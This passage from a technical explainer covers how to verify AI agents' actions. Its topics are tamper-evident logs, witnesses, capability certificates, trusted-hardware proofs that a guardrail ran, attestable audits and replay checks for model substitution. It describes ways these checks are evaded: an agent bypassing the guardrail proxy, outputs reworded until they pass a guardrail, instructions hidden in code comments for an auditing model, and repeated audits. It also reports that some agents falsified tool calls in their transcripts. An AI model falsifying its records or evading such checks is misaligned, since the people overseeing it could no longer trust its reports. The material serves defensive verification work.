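These proofs don't stop the company from keeping two logs. It could show the shop a log in which the pans order has an approval, and show the pan supplier one in which it has none. Each log would have its own root, and every inclusion and consistency proof within it would be correct. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls this equivocation, which means that the log's operator gives people conflicting proofs of what is at a given position.

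If the shop and the supplier compare roots, they will find the difference. Two different roots signed by the company for a log of the same size are also evidence they can show to anyone else. But a shop and its suppliers have little reason to exchange roots every night.

Independent witnesses can do this for the shop and suppliers. A witness remembers the last root it accepted from the company. When the company presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is correct. The witness never needs to read an order. The shop and suppliers then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. An honest witness that has signed one version of the log will not sign a conflicting version, because no consistency proof can connect the two.

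The level of protection depends on how many signatures are required. With $n$ witnesses and $k$ signatures required per root, the groups that sign two conflicting roots must share at least $2k - n$ members. If three of five witnesses must sign, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both versions accepted. If four must sign, the company would need three dishonest witnesses. The witnesses must also be independent of the company in practice, and five firms that it pays and can replace may not be.

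The company could maintain two separate logs undetected until someone compared them. Because it could never merge them again, a single comparison in a later dispute would expose it.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used logs like these since the 2010s. Browsers trust many certification authorities, and generally any of them can sign a certificate for any website. A careless or hacked authority could give a stranger a valid certificate for the shop's site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they sign to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and browsers check for these timestamps when they connect. The shop can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but does not prevent them.

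Public logs work especially well for web certificates, partly because certificates are already public, so anyone can read the entries and look for bad ones. An authority also gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs, because a browser can refuse it. Agent records have neither advantage. The shop doesn't want its orders published, so a public log could hold only their hashes, and only someone with the underlying records could spot a false entry. Suppliers also have no obligation to ask for a log receipt before they ship.

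Birkholz and colleagues extend the design from certificates to signed statements of any kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published their architecture on its standards track in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, such as a policy or an audit report, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The service must also log its admission rules, so that auditors can see which ones applied when a statement was added. For sensitive documents, the issuer can register a hash instead of the text.

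The software company could register $C$ with such a service and then register the root of its own log every night. A record that the company dated 14 June but did not register until 20 June would look suspicious. The shop should check which proofs the service offers before relying on it, since receipts must support inclusion proofs but support for consistency proofs is optional. The architecture's examples come from software supply chains, and it does not specify what a record of an agent's actions should contain.

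### Putting the tool list in the certificate

What the agent can do depends on more than the policy file. If somebody at the software company installs a web-browsing plug-in, the agent gains another route by which a customer's address could get out, which matters for rule B. An ordinary certificate would still be valid, because it ties the agent's name to its public key and neither has changed.

Zhou's capability-bound certificates address this. The certificate lists the agent's model, its permitted tools and limits on what it may delegate to other agents. Each tool has an identifier, a version, a hash and permissions. Software puts the whole list into a standard form and hashes it. When the agent asks for access to something, such as the key to the shop's bank account, the verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certificate. If somebody has added or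 replaced a tool, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access until the issuer signs a new certificate. New conversations and memories don't change the hash.

In tests with five agents and real model calls, Zhou's system, which also includes the ledger and replay checks, caught all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a tool with altered code. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. A more private version lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing the full tool list, so a supplier could check the agent without learning which products the software company uses. This version increases the time to verify a certificate from about 0.1 to 13.8 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a typical tool call.

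For open-source tools, the hash covers the source code. For closed-source tools, the issuer cannot see the code, so the hash covers only the public description, consisting of the name, the version and the API schema, which sets out the inputs and outputs. An email provider could change its tool to copy every message to an advertising partner without changing any of these, and the certificate would remain valid. Zhou suggests rerunning recorded requests to catch changed implementations, but that works only if the change affects the output, and silently copying messages would not.

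If an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, the certificate correctly shows that the agent can run code, but the verifier learns very little about what the agent might do with the tool. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt, so the company could delete rule A from the prompt and keep a valid certificate.

Frequent updates also make the scheme harder to run. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. But the design also requires a person or organisation to authorise every change, and 520 reviews a year are not negligible for a small company. The paper's remedies, certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept any minor version of a tool, save work by letting some changes through without review.

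The threat model doesn't cover the shop's main worry, because it allows for compromised agents but assumes that people and organisations are honest. If the software company gives the verifier last month's tool list, the hash will still match. The shop would need the bank, or somebody else outside the company, to control access to the tools and compare the list with what the agent can reach.

### Formats for agent records

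Tamper-evident logs work with any kind of data, so companies also need to agree on what an agent's record should contain. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format. A record can hold the messages in a session, the tool calls and their results, the model's reasoning where available, and system events such as a changed prompt. It names the model and can name the recording software. The company signs the whole record and can attach a receipt from a transparency service.

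This is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than a standard. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless renewed. The first version came out in February 2026 and a second on 31 August. Other proposals already build on it, and the IETF lists an architecture for auditing how agents delegate work among the documents that reference it.

The draft's security section states that a valid signature does not guarantee truthful contents, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. The slides for presenting the draft at an IETF meeting make a stronger claim: "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The draft also notes that a signer can disown a record by claiming that someone stole the signing key. A dated receipt from an independent log weakens that excuse for any record registered before the supposed theft.

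These records can themselves lead to violations of rule B, because they may contain customer addresses that the agent read. The draft suggests that companies may need to store personal data separately from the audit trail, delete it after the required period and keep only a cryptographic commitment. That protects the customers, but after the deletion an auditor can no longer read the email about the yellow house and can only use the commitment to check whether a copy that somebody else kept matches the original.

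*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the model provider sign each output together with a hash of the request, the model's identity, a one-time value and a sequence number. This too is an individual draft, dated 31 March 2026 and due to expire on 2 October unless renewed.

According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE developed TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would provide vendor-neutral governance. A TRACE record links the environment an agent ran in, the software, the policies applied, the classes of data involved and the tools used. It relies on trusted hardware for evidence about what ran and can anchor the result in a transparency log. TRACE combines IETF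 work but is not an IETF standard. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, the kind of hardware protection that TRACE requires, so it has a commercial interest in TRACE's adoption. Developers downloaded the reference library nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many agents produce TRACE records or whether anybody checks them.

### False entries and missing ones

If the agent pays 800 euros for the pans but the company's software records 480 from the start, the log is wrong even though the signature is valid, the record is in the tree and every witness has signed the root. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele say that software should sign a record only after the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, so until then the company can change the record undetected. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period but do nothing about a record that was false when the software first wrote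 it.

A log can be false even if the company is honest. An agent that controls its own recording can falsify or omit entries, as the draft on conversation records warns, and some of OpenAI's agents did falsify tool calls in their transcripts. Having a separate program record each tool call as it leaves the agent is safer, and safer still if the operator can't alter that program. Trusted hardware can help prevent such changes.

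An omitted action is harder to find than a false entry, because the log has no entry to compare with the facts. Sequence numbers help if the company deletes a record after numbering it. If the log goes from 41 to 43, someone can ask for record 42. But an action that never received a number leaves no gap in the sequence.

If a provider following Sharif's draft used one count for all its customers, a customer who received outputs 847,293 and 847,310 couldn't tell whether the provider had hidden the sixteen in between or sent them to other customers. The draft's list of checks for recipients also doesn't include looking for gaps. The software company would do better to number the orders separately for each supplier, so that a supplier that received order 15 and then order 17 would know to ask about order 16.

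Countersigning gives the other party its own evidence. In Zhou's ledger, the sender and the receiver both sign the record of an interaction. If the pan supplier keeps a copy of the June order with both signatures, the company can't deny the order or claim that it was for 480 euros. The supplier can also ask for an inclusion proof, and if the company can't produce one, that shows the order was left out of the log. A supplier that has been paid may not care whether the order is in the log, but the shop does, so the company's contract with the supplier should require the supplier to send its copies to the shop.

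Zhou's own version relies on the operator of a central ledger, such as the company that deploys the agents, not to leave records out. For the shop, that assumes away much of the problem. When several agents work in sequence, one missing record can also make many later actions untraceable. If the handover from a stock-checking agent to the purchasing agent is not recorded, an auditor cannot trace back to the person who requested the order, either from the order itself or from anything later agents did with the result.

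Rule A has a further safeguard because the bank records every payment from the shop's account. Each night, the company could sign a statement of the number of orders and their total value, even if there were none. The shop would compare this with its bank statement. If the company reported two orders for 600 euros and the bank shows a third for 800, the company has signed a false total, which is harder to explain away than a missing log entry. Suppliers could also follow the browsers' approach and refuse to ship without a receipt showing that the order is in the log. An order left out of the log would then not ship. A check that every payment must pass could prevent unrecorded payments altogether.

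Rule B has no equivalent of the bank, because the only other party to a leak may be the company that receives the addresses. A data broker that has just bought them will not countersign a record of the purchase. Honest recipients can help detect accidental leaks. For example, a supplier that finds a customer's address in the delivery notes can report the message, and the shop can then ask why the log doesn't contain it. To detect a deliberate leak, the shop would first have to find the address somewhere outside the company.

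## Proving with trusted hardware that a guardrail ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, can give the kitchenware shop evidence of which program handled an order, even though the software company controls the machine.

### From loading the code to checking the signature

Suppose the company puts its agent inside a public program, $f$, which blocks any payment above 500 euros unless the shop's owner has signed an approval. Jin, Duan and colleagues follow this procedure in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*:

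1. The company loads $f$ into the enclave. The TEE hashes the program as it loads and stores the result as the measurement $m$.
2. The program receives the shop's request $x$ and some private data $s$, which here is the company's agent with its prompts. Because $s$ arrives after the measurement, it has no effect on $m$.
3. The program runs the agent, applies the spending check and produces a response $r = f(x, s)$, say an order for 480 euros' worth of knives.
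4. The program computes $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$ and passes it to the TEE's attestation service.
5. The service puts $m$ and $d$ into an attestation document and signs it with a key that the company cannot read.

The shop receives $r$ and the document and makes three checks. It follows the certificate chain from the signature to a root key, which is Amazon's for Nitro Enclaves and Intel's for TDX processors. It compares $m$ with the value it expects for the published program. Then it hashes its own copy of $x$ and $r$ and compares the result with $d$.

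If the company removes the spending check, $m$ changes. If it edits the order after the program produces it, $d$ no longer matches. It also can't forge a document with the right values, because it doesn't have the signing key.

The TEE computes $m$ itself, but it signs whatever $d$ the program supplies, and a dishonest program could supply the hash of an order it never checked. So $d$ is useful only because the shop can read the code of $f$ and see that $f$ hashes the response it has just checked.

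The knife supplier needs $x$ to recompute $\mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$, and $x$ contains customer addresses if it includes the shop's order records. The company would then break rule B to prove that it kept rule A. Jin and colleagues allow $d = \mathrm{Hash}(r)$ when nobody needs evidence about the input. The program could also hash the input and the response separately, so that the supplier can check only the response's hash.

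### Why the code has to be public

Without the code, the shop could confirm only that $m$ equals a number the company gave it, and could not tell whether the program checks payments at all. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier in this position learns only that something with a given digest is running.

If the source code is public, the shop or someone it trusts can read it, build the program and calculate $m$. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many build tools write the current time or a folder name into the file, and either would change $m$. The company could instead publish the finished program for anyone to hash, but reviewers would find it much harder to work out what the program does.

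*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a full version of this check for routers, the services that pass customers' requests on to model providers. The customer reviews the router's source code and rebuilds it. The customer's software accepts the resulting measurement only if it matches the one the operator published and a public transparency log contains the same entry. The log prevents the operator from quietly giving one customer a different version. The design keeps the trusted program small enough for a single user, or the user's coding agent, to review, though a reviewer can still miss a back door.

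Jin and colleagues measure a much larger program. It includes the guardrail, a small Linux kernel, Node.js, Python and other system libraries, and a serious flaw in any of them could undermine the proof.

A measurement made at loading also doesn't cover later changes. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) considers confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that hold a complete operating system. In a common cloud set-up, the administrator can open a command line inside a running machine and change a file without altering the launch measurement. The paper's system measures the application separately and gives it decryption keys only if the result matches the user's policy. Imamura describes another remedy, a Linux feature that hashes files as the system uses them and adds each hash to a register that the operating system cannot rewrite.

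### Reusing an old attestation

In May, the shop's owner approves an 800-euro order for pans, and the enclave attests to it. In June, the agent places the same order in response to the same request, but nobody approves it. The company could send the May document again. Its signature is valid, $m$ is right, and $d$ matches because $x$ and $r$ are the same as in May.

To prevent this, the shop can add a nonce (a random value it uses only once) to each request. The nonce becomes part of $x$, so a document from May cannot match a request from June. A supplier can do something similar by putting a one-time number in its price quote, as long as $f$ copies that number into the order.

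Some attestations don't need a nonce. Imamura points out that a certificate for a completed audit only has to show that the audit produced a certain result, so the company can give the same certificate to many customers. If the hardware maker withdraws its trust in the platform version that issued the certificate, the certificate becomes invalid and the company has to rerun the audit on an updated platform.

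### Proof-of-Guardrail on a working agent

Jin and colleagues wanted users to be able to detect when a developer advertises a guardrail but skips or alters it. They tested their system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people on messaging platforms, with GPT-5.1 as its model. It ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key.

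At startup, a script in the measured image isolates the enclave from the network, starts a set of proxies, registers the guardrail and launches the agent. One proxy is a local model server, OpenClaw's only route to a model. All inputs, tool calls and outputs pass through this server, which applies the guardrail to them. A separate attestation server obtains the signed documents.

The team tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier with 8 billion parameters that labels content as safe or unsafe. Loki is a fact checker that splits a response into claims and searches the web for evidence on each one.

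They also ran the agent as a Telegram bot. In one conversation, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a new crypto token and requests an attested answer. The bot advises against it and supplies a document. This version leaves $x$ out of $d$, so the document covers the answer but not the question. The omission matters little here because the answer includes the token and the amount. But if the attested answer were only "Yes, that looks safe", a dishonest operator could present it as the reply to almost any question about safety.

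In the team's tests, verification detected tampering in all 10 attempts that changed a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 that changed a random byte of the document, and all 100 that altered the response. These results confirm that the software compares the right values, but the tests did not include harder attacks, such as an agent evading the guardrail from inside the enclave or an operator reusing an old document.

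| Average time | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The extra time comes from encryption and the network proxies. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds more, and checking one took 5. The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely (the 2.83-second average has a standard deviation of 1.66 seconds). These delays would not be a problem for an agent that restocks a shop overnight.

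The enclave's machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one, partly because it was much larger. The ordinary machine was a t3.micro, one of the smallest Amazon rents out, which is big enough for OpenClaw. A Nitro enclave has to keep the whole guardrail environment in memory, including the Linux kernel, so the team rented an m5.xlarge. An operator whose agent already needs a big machine would see a much smaller increase. At these prices, the shop's enclave would cost about $140 a month if it ran all the time and about $6 if it ran for an hour a night, not counting model fees.

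### What the proof covers

Neither the agent's model nor Llama Guard ran inside the enclave. The guardrail sent its requests to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to many models. The published code determines which address the program contacts and what it sends, and it can check the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right service. The attestation therefore shows that the guardrail code made the call and acted on the reply, but not which model replied. If OpenRouter had used a smaller, cheaper classifier, $m$ and $d$ would still have matched. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for any program that fetches data from the web, since trusted hardware can help show which site the data came from but not whether the data are correct.

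Even the right classifier makes mistakes. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe items, and the other 46% would pass with a valid proof. Of the items it flagged, 41% were safe. Of the items it let through, 13% were unsafe, compared with about 22% of all test items (a figure implied by the other rates). Loki caught 81% of the false items in its test but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

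A better guardrail would improve these rates without changing the proof, although a perfect one is impossible in general. The spending check is less prone to error because it only compares two numbers and verifies the owner's signature. A filter for rule B would have its own error rates.

The private agent is another weak point. It is left out of the measurement to keep it secret, so users can't tell what it contains. If it includes code that can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the proxy or get the attestation server to sign text that no guardrail has checked. Jin and colleagues suggest that the enclave accept only prompts and other non-executable material. The company's tools would then have to be part of the public program, so the company could keep its instructions to the agent secret but not, for example, the code that compares suppliers' prices.

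A dishonest operator can also test a harmful response against the public guardrail and reword it until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and has a valid proof for every answer. They advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and the wider community recommends, since few people will judge a guardrail's code for themselves.

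Finally, each document covers one response. On Telegram, users receive a document if they ask or the agent offers it. A response without a document might come from the enclave or from a second copy of the agent with no guardrail. The shop should therefore require a document for every order and compare the documents with its bank statement.

### Attaching a test result to a model

An operator can also attest to how a model performed in a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor doesn't want the provider to see the test questions and prepare the model for them.

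Both encrypt their material and send it to an enclave. The enclave decrypts it, runs the test in a sandbox and produces an overall result, $R$. It then publishes an attestation that contains $R$ and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the provider's model only if the model's hash matches the one in the published attestation. Each reply comes with a new attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and $R$.

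The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in Nitro Enclaves. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). It gave toxic responses in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model. It was much slower, producing 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while the GPU produced 202.

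Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave only about doubled the cost.

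The protocol also lets a provider test the compressed model and then offer customers the full one. An attestation shows that the provider made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The difference in the MMLU scores, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the compression and a different context size, is a reason for caution.

Every user session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory and no lasting storage, so nothing from one customer's prompts can reach another customer. This would weaken some spending rules. If the 500-euro limit applies to a whole evening, the spending check needs a record of earlier orders, and the company could reset the total to zero by restarting the enclave after the first 480-euro order. Somebody else, such as the bank, would have to keep the total.

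A test result applies only to the exact model tested, so the provider has to repeat the test after every update. Jin and colleagues see an advantage here for their own approach, which lets an operator change the agent and keep the same guardrail.

### Larger models and longer conversations

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended such attestations to larger models, using Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a test, the system records hashes of the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the score. For a single answer, it records hashes of the question and answer instead of the test data and score. Each item has its own hash, so a supplier could check an order without seeing the records behind it. The requester can also include a challenge as a nonce.

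For a conversation, the system adds a hash of everything the user and the model have said so far. The purchasing agent would need this because the same request can lead to different orders depending on what the agent has already read.

Large data sets required a new method. They may not fit into protected memory, so the program reads individual records from an ordinary disk, often in random order, and the operator could alter the disk in the meantime. A hash chain would give a different result for every order of reading. The system uses a multiset hash instead, which multiplies the hashes of all the records:

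$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b}$$

Here $M_b$ is the number of times record $b$ occurs in the collection $M$, and $h$ maps each record to an element of a large finite field. The product doesn't depend on the order of the records, so the system hashes each record together with its position to catch an operator that swaps records on the disk.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, and an attestation took roughly a second in the data-processing tests. Reading from disk can add far more overhead. Computing statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes with the measurements and 332 minutes without them.

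### What confidential GPUs cost

Those comparisons leave out the overhead of the TEE itself, because the baseline also ran in one. Schambach and colleagues measured that overhead for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with Intel TDX. Throughput overhead ranged from 35% to 63% and tended to fall as the GPU handled more requests at once. The delay before the first token grew by 11% to 38%, with smaller increases for longer prompts. Each transfer between the processor and the GPU requires encryption and extra copying, which matters less when the GPU has more work to do per transfer.

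The GPU needs its own attestation. Software in the virtual machine sends it a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and measurements of its state. The verifier checks the certificate chain, confirms that no certificates have been revoked, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA supplies this list, so the shop has to trust NVIDIA about what the GPU's firmware does, although it can read the spending check for itself.

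Attesting the virtual machine and the GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average. In this test, the verifier ran on the same computer and already had Intel's certificates. The team also skipped some checks, including Intel's verification of the signed report, because it was using pre-production hardware. A complete check over a network would probably take longer.

Llama Guard 3 is the same size as the model in this test, so an operator could run it on such a GPU instead of calling it through OpenRouter, and include its hash in the attestation. Users would then know which classifier had judged a response. The test didn't measure the overhead for the much larger models that many agents use.

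### Auditing code that stays private

If the software company wants to keep its address filter secret, Imamura's design would let it prove something about the filter without publishing it. The method uses two public tools, both running in TEEs:

- An attestable builder, an idea that Imamura takes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the private source code. It certifies that source code with the hash $h_S$ produced a program with the measurement $m_B$.
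- An attestable auditor runs tests on the source code. It certifies that code with the hash $h_S$ received certain verdicts.

The shop first checks that both tools match their public code. It then checks that $h_S$ and the build settings are the same in both certificates, and that $m_B$ equals the measurement of the running filter. If everything matches, the shop can conclude, without seeing the filter's code, that the running filter was built from code that received those verdicts.

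Imamura built a small version of the auditor that checks Python scripts for syntax errors and uses a program called Bandit to look for security problems. The prototype produces audit certificates but doesn't carry out the whole chain of checks. Bandit also can't check whether every outgoing message passes through an adequate address filter, which is what matters for rule B.

A language model might be able to check a guardrail's private code on an outsider's behalf. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes having a public model examine private code during attestation, and calls the result a "soft guarantee". In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the verifier writes questions, and an AI agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) searches the private code for answers and signs them. The agent can use a small model inside the TEE or send requests to a more capable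 one outside. Using the outside model allows more complex reasoning, but the company running it then receives information about the private code, and the verifier can't be sure which model answered. The quality of the audit depends heavily on the model. A dishonest guardrail operator could also hide instructions to the auditing model in its code comments.

The company can choose which certificates to show, as Imamura acknowledges. Suppose an AI auditor wrongly approves a bad filter one time in ten. If the company runs twenty independent audits, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval, and that certificate will be genuine. Imamura recommends that verifiers specify the audit settings they require, which stops the company from looking for an easier test. But if the auditor's answers vary, the company could still repeat the same test until it passes.

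### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used remote attestation in a consumer product since 2024. Its devices send AI requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) when a task needs a larger model than the device can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the goal is that nobody except the user, not even Apple, can access the personal data in a request. Apple uses PCC's attestations to support this privacy promise, not to prove that an agent followed a spending rule, but an operator could publish and check a guardrail's measurements in the same way.

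Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version so that researchers can compare it with the measurements in a transparency log. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple said that the user's device sends data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The device checks this before it sends any data, whereas a Telegram user who checks a document from Jin and colleagues' bot has already received the advice and perhaps acted on it. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a supplier whose software refuses any order that lacks an attestation for a publicly logged version of the spending check.

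Users rely on Apple to make the check properly, because it writes the software on both sides. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists source code that outsiders can read, including the component on the device that enforces the check. In *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered PCC's software on mobile devices, which let them send their own requests and benchmark the model. Software that the public can inspect can still have serious bugs. Apple paid a researcher 150,000 dollars for a flaw in PCC's start-up checks that let him divert data linked to users' requests (Belfiore, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, 2026).

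PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced it was extending PCC to Google Cloud, using Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent hardware vendors, so one dishonest or hacked vendor could not defeat it alone. Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

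MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the Google version was not complete when Apple announced it. Apple planned to add the remaining protections during the summer test period, publish all the binaries and update its security guide later in the year. Apple also uses human auditors for part of PCC. An Apple support page describes an independent examination of the controls over the system that provisions PCC, including whether they worked throughout the audit period.

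## Checking which model produced an output

The purchasing agent sends its requests to a model provider, perhaps through a router. The shop pays for a particular model, but any company handling the request could answer with a cheaper one under the same name. An attestation from trusted hardware could identify the model, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that most commercial model services lack the hardware. Without an attestation, a verifier has to infer the model from its outputs or check the computation.

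### What the answers give away

A provider that advertises a model with 405 billion parameters could save money by running the 70-billion version. It could also quantize the large model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Some providers may switch models just to cope with heavy demand. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of this a customer can detect.

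Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family and developer, but questions about its size or quantization got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" also made models from other companies misidentify themselves much more often.

Software classifiers can also learn to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier work, they told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to tell four models from their quantized copies, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

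Benchmarks were little better at detecting a substituted model. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on MMLU, and a quantized copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

A statistical test can compare a large set of the provider's answers with a set from the genuine model. For smaller models, this test detected a quantized copy in fewer than 20% of trials. It worked better on larger models, but not when the provider mixed answers from the genuine model and the quantized copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same as its false positive rate.

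The strongest evidence came from log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They are sensitive enough to the weights to reveal quantization. The customer needs a copy of the weights for comparison, which rules out closed models. The provider also has to return the scores, and four of the eleven providers in the survey, including Anthropic and AWS Bedrock, returned none in March 2025. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider.

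*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other providers' models, and covers the case where only some requests go to a different model. The auditor queries a reference endpoint to build a fingerprint of the claimed model, then tests whether the relay's answers are consistent with it. The method also estimates what share of requests the relay sent to a different model. Its benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, with several versions from families such as Claude and GPT, because a relay may well swap a model for a cheaper one from the same family. Because the fingerprint comes from the reference endpoint, a relay that forwards requests to the original provider will match it even if that provider has quietly quantized its own model.

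### Replaying a request

In a replay check, the verifier takes the record of one request, reruns the declared model on the same input with the same settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. In Zhou's version, the agent's certificate specifies how reproducible its outputs are. Under a guarantee of exact reproduction, any difference counts as a violation. Under a guarantee of statistical reproduction, the two texts must be similar enough to pass a threshold. With neither guarantee, the check is inconclusive.

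The recorded input has to be genuine. Otherwise the software company could choose the order it wanted to place, then write a request that makes the declared model produce it. The sender's signature in Zhou's ledger guards against this, because it covers a hash of the input. The shop could sign the order records it sends each night, and the company could commit to its system prompt in advance.

Someone also has to run the declared model. If its weights are public, the shop can hire anyone with suitable hardware to do this. If they are secret, the shop has to rely on the model provider to run the replay. The replay could then reveal that a software company used a different model, but not that the provider substituted the same cheaper model both times.

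Even with the right model, an honest replay may not match the original output. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, and computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits, rounding after each operation. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. On a GPU, this order can depend on the chip, the software library and how many other customers' requests the machine is processing at once.

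These tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two candidates have almost the same score. One run might produce "twelve pans" and another "a dozen pans", and each then continues from different text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services running Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, set to always choose the most probable token. The outputs never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the models.

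Engineers can remove the differences by controlling the order of the operations. Allen and colleagues describe RepOps, a library that does this and gives identical results on different kinds of hardware. A verifier can rely on RepOps only if the provider used it for the original run.

### How closely honest runs agree

Zhou measured the agreement between repeated runs of nine models from seven companies. Each model received 100 prompts from six kinds of task, ten times each, through OpenRouter with the randomness setting at zero. The paper reports a total of 5,400 calls, although this design implies 9,000. The main score, CharMatch, is the number of positions at which two texts have the same character, divided by the length of the longer text.

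| Model | Average CharMatch between its own runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest score is 5.8 times the lowest. Across all nine models, two runs of the same model averaged 0.538, while runs of different models averaged 0.114.

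CharMatch can give nearly identical texts a low score, because one extra letter near the start shifts every later character. Comparing the words the texts share gave scores of 0.710 for the same model and 0.321 for different models. Zhou also cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which more than 98% of tokens matched when the sampling settings were fixed. A verifier who controls the set-up can therefore expect much better agreement than an OpenRouter customer.

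The averages are far apart, but a verifier has to judge individual outputs. At the best single CharMatch threshold in the study, 0.146, the share of honest replays that fail and the share of substitutes that pass add up to about 43 percentage points. Zhou suggests thresholds of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The average score for different models is 0.114, so a typical substitute would pass the prose threshold, although Zhou writes that this average is well below it. Scores for prose alone may differ from the overall average, so the shop should ask for them before it relies on this test for emails to suppliers. Zhou also proposes flagging an output if any of four similarity measures is too low, which catches more substitutes but raises more false alarms.

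Replay worked very well when the verifier had the original weights and the substitute model differed substantially from the original. In another experiment, Zhou fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to add hidden backdoors. On ordinary prompts, the modified models' answers had an average CharMatch of 0.057 with the original models' answers, and the detection rate was at least 90% in every configuration.

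### What a run of clean checks shows

Suppose a verifier replays some of the agent's requests and every one passes. Let $p$ be the share of all requests whose outputs would fail the test. If the verifier picks $n$ requests at random, the probability that all of them pass is
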